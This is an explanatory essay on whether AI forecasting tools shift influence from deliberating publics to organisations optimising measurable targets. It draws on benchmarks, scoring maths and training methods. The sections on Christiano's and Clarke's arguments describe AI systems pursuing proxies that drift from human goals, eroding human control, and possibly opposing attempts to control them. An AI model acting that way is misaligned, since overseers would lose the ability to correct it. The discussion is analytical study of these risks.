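# Does AI forecasting favour optimising actors over deliberating publics?

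## AI forecasting and the two kinds of actor

AI forecasting is the use of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate how likely future events are, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, who will win an election, or how many cars a company will deliver this quarter. Until recently this was skilled human work. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that the best amateur forecasters, known as superforecasters, could tell what would and would not happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters still beat language models comfortably. By the end of 2026 the models performed about as well as the best humans and cost a few dollars a question.

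Easy access to forecasts helps anyone who has to choose between actions. It also helps with strategic analysis, which means working out which actions would achieve a goal, given how others are likely to respond. But it may help some actors more than others. A company that already knows which number it wants to raise can use a forecast right away, while a town debating what to do with its riverfront must first decide what it wants, and it can't get that from a forecast. This is why one might suspect that AI forecasting favours organisations that pursue measurable targets over publics that decide through discussion.

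### How a forecasting system works

A forecasting system is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with the help of search tools and a multi-step research program. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, gives an example. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander wanted to know whether it would succeed. Because "succeed" is too vague to forecast, he asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040.

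Two minutes in, the system had started three subagents (extra runs of the model, each with its own piece of the research) and read 16 websites. At that moment it was looking into whether an air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes it returned an answer of 7%, with 212 sources, for $8. The written explanation listed hurdles that the project would have to clear one after another. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. The project's own plan puts products five to seven years away or more. People may not bother with a daily nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. And the United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to prove. Chains like this drag a probability down quickly. Four hurdles at even odds, each assuming success at the ones before, multiply out to about 6%. (Those odds are only an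 illustration; the system did not publish a number for each hurdle.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the steps in between for a rival system from Cassi AI. The program breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. It fetches the results and discards any that are out of date or irrelevant. Several different models then read the remaining material and each produce a forecast. Another model goes through their reasoning and writes the final number.

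The forecasting platform Metaculus runs some simple bots and has published their instructions. Before giving a percentage, the bots must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could turn out to be yes. Metaculus also tells them that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly.

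Combining several estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. If three runs give 4%, 7% and 30%, the last because it misread an article, the median is still 7%. This works only to the extent that the errors differ, and models trained on much the same text and given the same news will share some of them. The choice of bots also matters. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the best single bot finished 4.51 points per question behind a team of professionals, while medians of the best two to ten bots finished about 2 points behind. Adding dozens of weaker bots made the result worse again.

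Alexander tried the cold question on a second system, from the start-up Preseen, which gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and nobody can check them until 2040. But AI has clearly lowered the price of a forecast. One from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI's speed also allows more thorough research than most people would do for a single probability. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with Preseen describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another.

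### Marking a forecast

A single forecast can't be right or wrong unless it is 0% or 100%. If somebody gives an event a 7% chance and it happens, the forecaster may be bad or just unlucky. The difference shows over many questions, and it is usually measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

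The Iowa Senate race of November 2026 makes a convenient example. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning. On Polymarket, a market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, Turek stood at 43%. Turek won, so the outcome counts as 1:

Good Judgment: (1 − 0.52)² = 0.230

Polymarket: (1 − 0.43)² = 0.325

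*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports average scores across 16 races of 0.086 for Good Judgment's forecasters and 0.101 for the market. These figures assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which had not yet been called. A Republican win there would change them to 0.108 and 0.130.

Why square the difference? Because with squaring, a forecaster expects the best score by saying exactly what they believe. Suppose they think an event has probability *p* and announce *q*. With probability *p* they will score (1 − *q*)², and otherwise *q*². The expected score is

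*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21; rounding up to a confident 100% makes it 0.30. Without the squaring, the advice flips. On a rule that simply took the distance between forecast and outcome, saying 70% would cost 0.42 on average and saying 100% only 0.30, so everyone would exaggerate. (Even the Brier score does not protect against a contestant who cares only about coming first. That person may do well to gamble.)

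The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so anyone can score very well by forecasting near-certain events such as sunrises. You can therefore learn little about a forecaster's skill from a score alone. A fair comparison requires giving everyone the same questions or correcting for how hard the questions were.

### Level with the best people, more or less

Metaculus has run the most direct contest. In each round a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions about events still to come, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus uses its own points scale, on which zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

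| Round | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals in the first year, but nearly all of the gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Two equally good teams would finish at least 0.26 points apart by luck about 93% of the time. That doesn't prove the teams are equal, since the samples are small. In spring, with 99 questions, the data were consistent with anything from a professional lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. The best individual people still have some advantage. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

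The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to both people and machines. Participants score more the closer they are to the right answer and the longer they have been close to it. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on the site had put the chance of a bot winning the tournament at 15%. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four start-ups with more than $15 million in funding between them. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that four months is a short horizon. The Preseen collaborator at Telling the Future considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

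The third piece of evidence is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish the superforecasters from several AI systems, including Cassi's and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. The institute added that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

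Good Judgment objected within days. The superforecasters' predictions in ForecastBench date from July 2024, so the institute was comparing machines that improve every month with human forecasts that were two years old. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, those superforecasters also had little chance to update and worked largely alone, whereas teams do better than individuals. The company has an obvious interest, but the objection is fair. The institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where a team of people answered current questions. Good Judgment's July article supported its case by citing Metaculus's report that professionals led by a large margin, but the spring and summer results have since superseded that report.

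A more interesting complaint is that a system could score well on ForecastBench's market questions by more or less repeating the recent market price that every participant is shown. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of several hundred entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each did significantly better than the market when tested alone. Dominus thinks it is reasonable to test them this way because other people had singled both out beforehand.

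This is a high bar, though. The scoring uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later than the price participants saw. The reasoning is that a system with search tools can look up the latest price. About a quarter of the entries on the published leaderboard beat the older price, some of them no doubt through luck. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so if failing the corrected test counts against the AI systems, it also counts against the superforecasters they have caught up with.

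Some of these systems also profit by betting against the market price, which they couldn't do if they only echoed it. FutureSearch's holdings on the betting exchange Kalshi rose 6% between June and September 2026 from a starting value of $100,000. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. These are hand-picked successes, and bots that went broke rarely get written about. Astral Codex Ten suggests that much of the advantage comes from a program's ability to go through hundreds of small, neglected markets a week, which no person has time for. That is a real advantage, but it isn't the same as forecasting better than everyone else.

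AI forecasting systems are about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions over a few months, though they may not add much where a busy market has already set a price. It is less clear how well they handle other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-range and conditional forecasts as unproven. Conditional forecasts are predictions of what will happen if someone takes a given action. The lack of proof matters to any firm or parliament that wants to use forecasts to make decisions.

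### Optimisers, publics and proxies

An optimising actor, or optimiser, is an organisation or automated system that repeatedly adjusts its actions to raise a measured quantity such as profit, votes or clicks. A trading program is the clearest example. It buys and sells, then the program or its owner changes the settings in response to the profit, and the cycle repeats. Hedge funds come close to this type. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of Preseen's founders describes them as normally the quickest to buy AI forecasts.

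A deliberating public is a group of people who decide together by exchanging reasons, directly or through bodies such as parliaments and citizens' assemblies. Its distinguishing feature is that the goal itself is open to argument. Someone can say that the group has been worrying about the wrong thing, and the group may change its mind if the case is good enough.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that somebody pursues in place of something people care about that is harder to measure. A school tries to raise test scores because learning is hard to see, and a news site counts clicks because it can't tell how many readers came away better informed. Proxies are often sensible, but they become a problem when an organisation gets good at raising the number without improving what it stands for, as when a school drills its pupils on last year's exam papers.

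In the colds example, a company that makes nasal sprays would want to know how many it will sell at each price, and it can use a decent forecast of that directly in a decision. A forecast also helps a legislature that is thinking of funding the research, but it leaves the legislature with more to work out. The legislature still has to decide whether a 7% chance of halving colds is worth the money, compared with cancer screening or lower taxes.

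Real organisations don't fit these definitions neatly, and political parties fit them less neatly than most. During a campaign, a party looks like a pure optimiser, as staff test slogans, watch the polls and move money to closely contested districts to win more votes. But a party also has members who argue about what it stands for, and they sometimes adopt a policy knowing that it will lose votes. Votes are also a proxy, for public approval according to some people and for the power to carry out a programme according to others.

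A central bank with an inflation target seems an easier case. It adjusts interest rates every few weeks to keep inflation near that target, usually around 2%. At the Bank of England, nine people debate the interest rate and vote on it, which is deliberation by any ordinary standard. But they can't choose a different goal, because the government sets the target and answers to Parliament for it. The public has argued about the goal, or at least its representatives could have, and has then handed the pursuit of it to an optimiser. If better forecasts make the bank better at its job, the public also gains, provided that the inflation index is a good enough proxy for what people wanted from stable prices.

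"Optimiser" is not a term of criticism, since it also describes the charity that counts lives saved, which most people would like to succeed. Like the trading firm, the charity picks a number, moves money to whatever raises it and checks again. But its number is less certain than it looks, because nobody can identify the child who would have died without a mosquito net. Staff use clinical trials and the number of nets they handed out to estimate how many deaths they have prevented, so the charity never gets the sharp correction that a trader gets from losing money. Somebody also had to decide to count lives rather than, say, years of schooling, and that choice belongs at the deliberating end even if a few trustees made it quickly.

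A citizens' assembly, where organisers pick residents by lottery to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations, is about as close to a deliberating public as institutions get. But if the funder judges assemblies by how satisfied participants say they were, an organiser who wants the next contract has a reason to keep the event pleasant. That could mean steering away from the most bitter disagreement or leaving out a forecast that would upset people. Satisfaction is a poor proxy for good deliberation, because how much people enjoyed an assembly may not reflect whether it taught them anything or changed their minds. The assembly would then contain both kinds of actor, with members deliberating and the organiser optimising for their satisfaction.

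The two kinds of actor are better thought of as ends of a scale. At the optimising end, the target number is fixed, adjustments are frequent, and nobody has the job of asking whether the target is the right one. Towards the deliberating end, people argue about the goal as well as the means, and there may be no agreed number. Most organisations have parts at several points on the scale, and those parts move. A party, for example, drifts towards the optimising end as an election approaches. Who gains from AI forecasting therefore depends partly on what happens inside organisations. If a party's campaign office gets much better at predicting which message wins votes while its conference argues as before, the campaign office will have more say in what the party does, even though nobody decided that it should.

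## What it means for a tool to favour one side

Suppose a town and a property developer are arguing over a riverfront, and both decide to use the same forecasting system. The system could favour the developer in at least four ways. The developer might gain more in absolute terms, say $500,000 a year against the town's $100,000. It might gain sooner, because its staff can start this week and the town has to wait for next year's budget. It might gain at the town's expense, leaving residents worse off than if nobody had the system. Or the balance of control might shift, so that the developer gets its way more often on matters that affect them both.

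One of these can happen without the others. A head start hardly matters if it only means that the developer saves on consultants a year earlier, but it matters a good deal if the council approves a twelve-storey block before the town gets its own system, because the block will still be there afterwards.

### Gaining ability and losing influence

The shift in control is the easiest to miss, because it can happen while both sides are doing better. Say the town and the developer settle twelve disputed points a year, such as building heights, parking and access to the water. Each side's chance of winning a point is proportional to how well it has prepared. Economists often model lobbying and lawsuits roughly this way. Forecasts of floods and traffic help both sides prepare and make each win more valuable, because both sides get better at asking for the right things.

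| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Town's preparation | 20 | 30 |
| Developer's preparation | 10 | 30 |
| Points the town wins | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Value of each point to whoever wins it | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Total value to the town | $800,000 | $900,000 |
| Total value to the developer | $400,000 | $900,000 |

The town is better prepared and $100,000 richer, but it now decides half of the disputed points instead of two thirds. The odds of the town winning a point equal its preparation divided by the developer's. If the town's preparation improves by a factor *g* and the developer's by a factor *h*, those odds change by a factor of *g*/*h*. Here *g* is 1.5 and *h* is 3, so the odds halve from 2:1 to 1:1. The town loses influence whenever *g* is smaller than *h*, even if its own preparation improves a great deal. This is why relative gain matters for control. Relative gain is how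 much more one side's ability to get what it wants rises than the other's.

The town could also end up poorer. If better forecasts raised the value of a point only to $120,000, its six wins would bring in $720,000, less than before. The town would break even at about $133,000 a point.

Some uses of a forecast involve no contest. When the town uses one to decide when to close its flood gates, it takes nothing from the developer. And some residents would happily give up two points a year for $100,000, but they would then depend more on the developer wanting roughly what they want.

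### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a much larger version of this problem in a 2019 post, "What failure looks like". In one of his examples, somebody wants a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice. They can try out many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever is most likely to sway him. They can easily find out whether people have changed their vote, so each attempt improves the next. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because that depends on what sort of society he wants and whether she would help bring it about. No count of votes will show whether that help was any good.

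Organisations have always found measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argued that machine learning would widen this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. People would try to benefit by giving the machines proxies for their real goals, and the proxies would gradually diverge from those goals.

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives an example without advanced AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers also learned to misreport crimes or leave them out. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

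People can notice this kind of problem and change the measure. Christiano expected that to work for a while, until the systems became so complicated that fixing them also required trial and error against some measure. Human discussion about what kind of future to build would then matter less and less. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because incomes would still be rising. Clarke points out that people who think things are going well will have figures to cite, while those who disagree may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

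In this story, AI runs a very large part of the economy, and its developers have not learned how to make it try to do what they intend. A firm that asks a forecasting system for odds is a much milder case. But part of the mechanism doesn't depend on those assumptions. If trial and error improves faster than discussion does, people who can use trial and error gain an advantage over people who can't, even when every machine does what its owner wants.

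### The objection from precedent

People have coped with powerful new methods of optimisation before. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of finding the best mix of quantities within a set of limits. It solved many planning problems that had been out of reach. Dantzig also tried it on his own diet, and the answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and tried again, and the new answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he went back to common sense. Computers are now everywhere, and people still care about love and justice, which no program can calculate. On this view, people try a new tool on everything, find out where it fails and stop using it there.

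One reply is that Dantzig could see that his diet program had recommended vinegar, and he could refuse to drink it. An automated system that places trades or chooses messages acts before anyone has reviewed each decision, and its mistakes can look like success. This reply works well for such systems, but it is weaker for a forecasting system that only gives a percentage to a person, who can ignore it as Dantzig ignored the program's recommendation of bouillon cubes.

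Clarke replies with precedents that went the other way, of which the colonisation of New Zealand is the closest to the riverfront example. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe had a strong reason to take part, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. But the British used the land they bought to bring in more settlers. In 1848 they acquired over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future. The tribes collectively lost control even though each one that traded for guns had acted sensibly.

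Farming may be another case. There is some evidence that it made people less healthy, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute this. Farming communities still grew until they could displace hunter-gatherers, and after a few generations they had too many people to feed, and too few of the old skills, to return to foraging. Competition between energy companies, lobbying and early scientific uncertainty all delayed action on climate change.

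Clarke draws several general mechanisms from these cases. Competitors who hold back alone lose out, the people who profit resist regulation, and society comes to depend on the new technology. Another is that AI systems might oppose attempts to control them, but this has little to do with current forecasting tools. The other mechanisms could apply to a firm that feels it must use AI forecasts because its rivals do.

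These examples show that a group can grow richer and lose control, but not how often it happens. Clarke chose them because they fit, and leaves the search for cases where the same pressures did not lock anything in to future work. The Māori also lost much of their land to military force, which a property developer does not have, even with excellent forecasts.

Other critics doubt that the pressure to optimise is very strong. Politicians regularly ignore what most economists recommend for raising GDP, even though GDP is easy to measure. Rival optimisers may also cancel each other out. Christiano replied that firms do pursue money and user growth, and that his claim was about relative influence, not whether AI does more good than harm. Even if rivals do cancel out, that is only a partial protection. Two parties that test every slogan on voters may finish level, but the test results will still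 have determined what the election was about.

GDP raises a further difficulty for Christiano's distinction. It is easy to measure, but a country has at most a few hundred GDP figures to learn from. For something to be easy to improve by trial and error, the results also have to come in often.

### Who can use what the model knows

Lukas Finnveden made the narrower point, in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research group Forethought, that an AI might have an ability that its users can't apply to their own goals. ("Epistemics" here means how people work out what is true.) Developers train a model by scoring its answers and reinforcing the good ones. If the goal is to sell more nasal spray, developers can use sales figures as the score. If the goal is sound advice on whether a town should put housing or a park on its riverfront, somebody has to judge the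 advice, and a model trained on those judgments may learn to write advice that people like. The same model could then be more useful to the nasal spray seller than to the town.

Finnveden thinks this would be undesirable even if there were no danger of AI taking over. His first example is that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. His second is that it is easier to tell whether you have built a powerful technology than whether you correctly forecast that releasing it would cause a catastrophe.

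Forecasting doesn't clearly belong to either side of this divide. Forethought groups it with policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, as work that helps people understand the world and usually gets worse feedback than building things does. But a forecast about next month's election can be clearly scored next month, so short-range forecasting is one of the easiest to train of the skills a deliberating public needs. Finnveden recommends improving AI at forecasting and strategic analysis to help understanding keep up with technology. Better forecasting will help the public if its main weakness is that it can't tell what will happen, but not much if its main weakness is that it can't settle what it wants.

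### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in place, the case that AI forecasting favours optimising actors runs as follows:

1. AI improves fastest on scoreable targets, meaning outcomes that somebody can check against a clear rule.
2. An actor with one measured goal can turn forecasts into gains more easily than a public whose members want different things.
3. Optimising actors adopt the tools first.
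4. Part of their gain comes from predicting what the public will do, or from gaming the forecasts that the public relies on.
5. The help that AI gives to public deliberation does not make up the difference.

Therefore AI forecasting shifts control over shared outcomes from deliberating publics to optimising actors.

The conclusion can stand without the premises about spying and gaming, though both would make matters worse. In the riverfront example, the town lost influence even though the developer never predicted how residents would behave or tampered with anybody's forecast. Early adoption produces only a temporary lead unless the early adopters use that lead to do something hard to undo. Forethought thinks that, if these abilities become powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that they can check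 one another.

The conclusion depends on the premise that AI helps deliberating publics less than it helps optimising actors. If AI made the town three times as good at preparing its case, as it did for the developer, the town would still win eight points in twelve, however cleverly the developer used its forecasts. This premise is also the hardest to test, because there is no agreed measure of how well a town deliberates.

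### The levelling thesis

The opposing view is that AI forecasting most helps people who had no good forecasts before. A residents' association could not hire superforecasters or even decent analysts, as a large firm could, but it can now get an answer for about $8. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that language models had overtaken the typical member of the public by October 2025, well before any system matched the best human forecasters. Someone who forecasts about as well as the average person therefore gains a lot of accuracy by asking a model, while someone who already employs the best forecasters saves some money.

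The riverfront example also supports this view with different starting numbers. Suppose that the developer has expensive consultants and starts at 30, while the residents start at 10 and win three of the twelve points. A cheap system then raises anyone below 30 to 30, and the residents now win six points. Whether forecasting widens or narrows a gap depends on whether it multiplies the abilities people already have or supplies the ones they lack.

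Easily available analysis may also make it harder to get away with misleading or self-serving behaviour. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* sketches tools that would let anyone look up a superforecaster-level probability as easily as they search the web. Another would give everyone professional-quality political analysis, drawn from public sources, that made self-serving behaviour easy to see. A developer who promises the council 400 permanent jobs would know that any resident could check what similar projects delivered. Some developers would make more honest promises as a result. Others had been relying on nobody having the time to check, so the public would gain and these optimisers would lose.

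Forecasts might even help Bob. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI asked how to vote could describe what the country would probably look like under each candidate, then discuss which future the voter prefers. The AI would supply the predictions and let Bob choose the goal. This is close to the kind of help that Christiano thought trial and error could not provide, but it relies on long-range conditional forecasts, which are still unproven.

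The levelling thesis has weak points. The tools in Forethought's article are design sketches, and people who can look something up do not always do so. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander expects finance to change first, and savvy businesses and campaign consultants to use the forecasts. He is pessimistic about the general public, since people already repeat false claims that they could check in a moment with the AI on their phones. He also suggests, more hopefully, that many years of accurate forecasts might slowly lead people to trust the machines.

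A reader of Forethought's article with experience of scenario planning said that much of the benefit of such exercises comes from getting the relevant people to think about the future together. If a computer gives them four options, the reader warned, they may lose the skill of imagining a fifth. Skipping the meeting does little harm to a firm that wants a sales figure, but thinking together is much of the purpose of public deliberation.

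### Whom a ceiling would help

How far these gains can go depends on how much better than people AI can get. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that in many areas people are already close to the limit of possible performance. They said some error is unavoidable because the events themselves are partly random. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan said on a podcast from the digital rights group EFF that there would never be a magic piece of text that could persuade you of something you never wanted to believe.

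*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be. That judgement was premature for forecasting. The best systems have caught up with professional teams, which is what one would expect to see whether they had reached a ceiling or were still improving.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves says he thinks there is a real ceiling on forecasting accuracy. In 2010, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were barely better than polls and very simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and box-office takings. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. But he doesn't think this limit makes AI a normal technology, because he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things.

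Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches uncertain. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, the professionals' Brier score is 0.13 better than always saying 50%. The markets in the sports study beat that baseline by only 0.04. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will forecast much better than the best people. He roughly estimates that when a market gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, the best possible AI would have given it between 54% and 62% on average.

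A four-point improvement could be worth a lot to a trader. Suppose the market says 50% on a large set of questions, and a better forecaster correctly says 64% on half of them and 36% on the other half. The better forecaster's average forecast for the events that do happen is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%, four points above the market's. Someone trading on those forecasts could pay 50 cents for contracts worth 64 cents on average, a 28% return before fees and before other traders moved the price. A small improvement on human forecasts would be most valuable to people who can place many bets.

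If forecasts could not get any more accurate, latecomers would benefit, because nobody could stay ahead by buying a better forecaster. The town would catch up as soon as it had access. Something like this is already happening on Kalshi. Alexander asked the Preseen developer who had made nearly $2 million there whether he could do it again. He said no, because his program had taken the easy money and other people with similar programs were now competing for the rest. But even with a ceiling on accuracy, a trading firm can ask questions and act on the answers all day, while a council may meet only once a month.

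Persuasion seems less likely to have a ceiling at the human level. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters shifted these ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI shifted them by about 13 points more. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real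 donations for Save the Children.

Neither supporting a policy nor giving to a charity is clearly against a person's interests, so these results don't strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The source of the AI's advantage also fits their view better than the headline result does. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. People may be near the limit of how persuasive 50 words can be, but a machine can write far more words than they can in the same time. A campaign has no reason to hold its AI to human speed. If forecasting has a limit and persuasion by text doesn't, the town and the developer could make equally good predictions, and whichever of them ran more conversations with voters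 would still have the advantage.

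## Scoreable targets and fast feedback

The argument that AI forecasting favours optimisers begins with the claim that AI improves fastest on scoreable targets because of how developers train it. To teach a model to forecast, they ask it for the probability of an event and score its answer against what happened. A training program then adjusts the model to make forecasts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and developers repeat this thousands of times. They can't train a model this way on questions without checkable answers, because they have nothing to score the forecasts against.

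### How a model learns from outcomes

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a simple version in which the reward is the negative Brier score. The best reward is 0 and the worst is −1. A model that gives no usable number gets −1 under a strict rule. Under a softer rule it gets −0.25, the same reward as for a forecast of 50%.

In *FutureWorld* (2026), the model can also search the web. It tries each question several times, and the training method compares the attempts. Suppose the question was whether a council would approve a block of flats by June, and the council did approve it:

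| Attempt | Forecast | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | −0.01 |
| Second | 70% | −0.09 |
| Third | 60% | −0.16 |
| Fourth | 20% | −0.64 |

The average reward is −0.225. The method makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the first three attempts, especially the first, and less likely to repeat what it did in the fourth. This includes its searches, so if the first attempt did well because it found the minutes of a planning meeting, the model becomes more likely to look for minutes next time. After eight days of training on live events, the model forecast better on a fixed set of 500 questions.

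A single outcome can reward the wrong forecast. If approval really had a 70% chance, the second attempt was the best forecast, yet the first got a higher reward. A forecast of 70% earns the best average reward only over many such questions, so training needs a lot of them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5–10%. But it warns that models' forecasts may drift towards 0% and 100% if training goes on too long, which is probably a sign that the models have stopped researching and reasoning properly.

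Live events are also slow to produce outcomes, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, so developers try to avoid the wait. They can generate tens of thousands of questions from news articles, or train on market prices, which change daily but include traders' mistakes. They can also test a model on past events. The Hindustan Times describes start-ups that wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and see how different instructions would have changed its forecast. A forecast of next year's harvest takes a year to score, but a developer can score forecasts of the last twenty harvests in an afternoon. However, the model may have read about those harvests during its original training.

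### Finding out whether the tool works for you

A town that uses such a system benefits from this training without supplying any outcomes itself. But to find out whether the system works on its own decisions, the town still has to compare the system's forecasts with whatever it relied on before, over enough questions to rule out luck.

How many is enough depends on the average improvement in Brier score, *d*, and on how much the gap between the two scores jumps about from one question to the next. The standard deviation of that gap is *s*. For a test that detects a real improvement 80% of the time and reports a difference that isn't there 5% of the time, the number of independent questions is about

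*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/*d*² ≈ 7.85 × *s*²/*d*²

If *s* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.02, the formula gives about 785 questions. An *s* of 0.2 is roughly right for two forecasters who differ by 20 percentage points on events that could easily go either way. A *d* of 0.02 was the gap between the superforecasters (0.039) and the best AI (0.059) on ForecastBench's market questions in April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which describes the lead as striking.

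A trading desk that scores 200 independent questions a day has enough to detect the improvement in four days, and it can also check its profits. A council that makes 12 comparable decisions a year needs about 65 years, by which time the system it set out to test will no longer be in use. Detecting a larger improvement, of 0.05, would take only 126 questions, but the council would still need more than ten years.

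Treating the desk's questions as independent makes its feedback look faster than it is, though. If most of its 200 questions are about share prices, one surprise from the central bank can make half of them come out the same way. If the score gaps for any two questions on the same day have a correlation of just 0.05, 200 questions carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, because 200/(1 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 18. The desk would then need 43 days instead of four. Asking more questions each day would hardly help, since at that correlation even a million questions a day carry no more information than 20 independent ones.

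Forty-three days is still far better than 65 years, and the assumptions fit the council poorly too. A vote on a tram line and a vote on library hours are hardly comparable. Many of the forecasts the council wants are also conditional, such as how much traffic a tower would bring if the council approved it. If the council rejects the tower, nobody can score that forecast.

Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests full-time, has the same problem. It scored bots on 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament but could not reliably tell the top ten apart. It also asked bot makers how they had built their systems, then checked 33 features against the results of about 40 bots. Four features passed the usual significance test, where chance alone would produce one or two, but none did after a correction for the number of tests. So it is still unclear which design choices, beyond using a strong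 model, make a good forecasting bot.

The council could shorten its wait. It could attach several short-range questions to each decision, such as construction costs and visitor numbers, though accurate forecasts of those wouldn't show that the decision was wise. A hundred similar councils could pool their records and have 785 decisions in about eight months. The council could also rely on somebody else's test. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models on 3,000 questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. With the same *s*, that is enough to detect a Brier difference of about 0.01. But the council would then have to assume that a model's skill on Polymarket's questions is some guide to its skill on trams.

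### Accuracy by type of question

If AI improves fastest where feedback is plentiful, it should have caught up with people first on questions about long statistical series and later on questions about one-off events. ForecastBench separates dataset questions, which come from statistical series, from market questions, which are more often about events with no close precedent.

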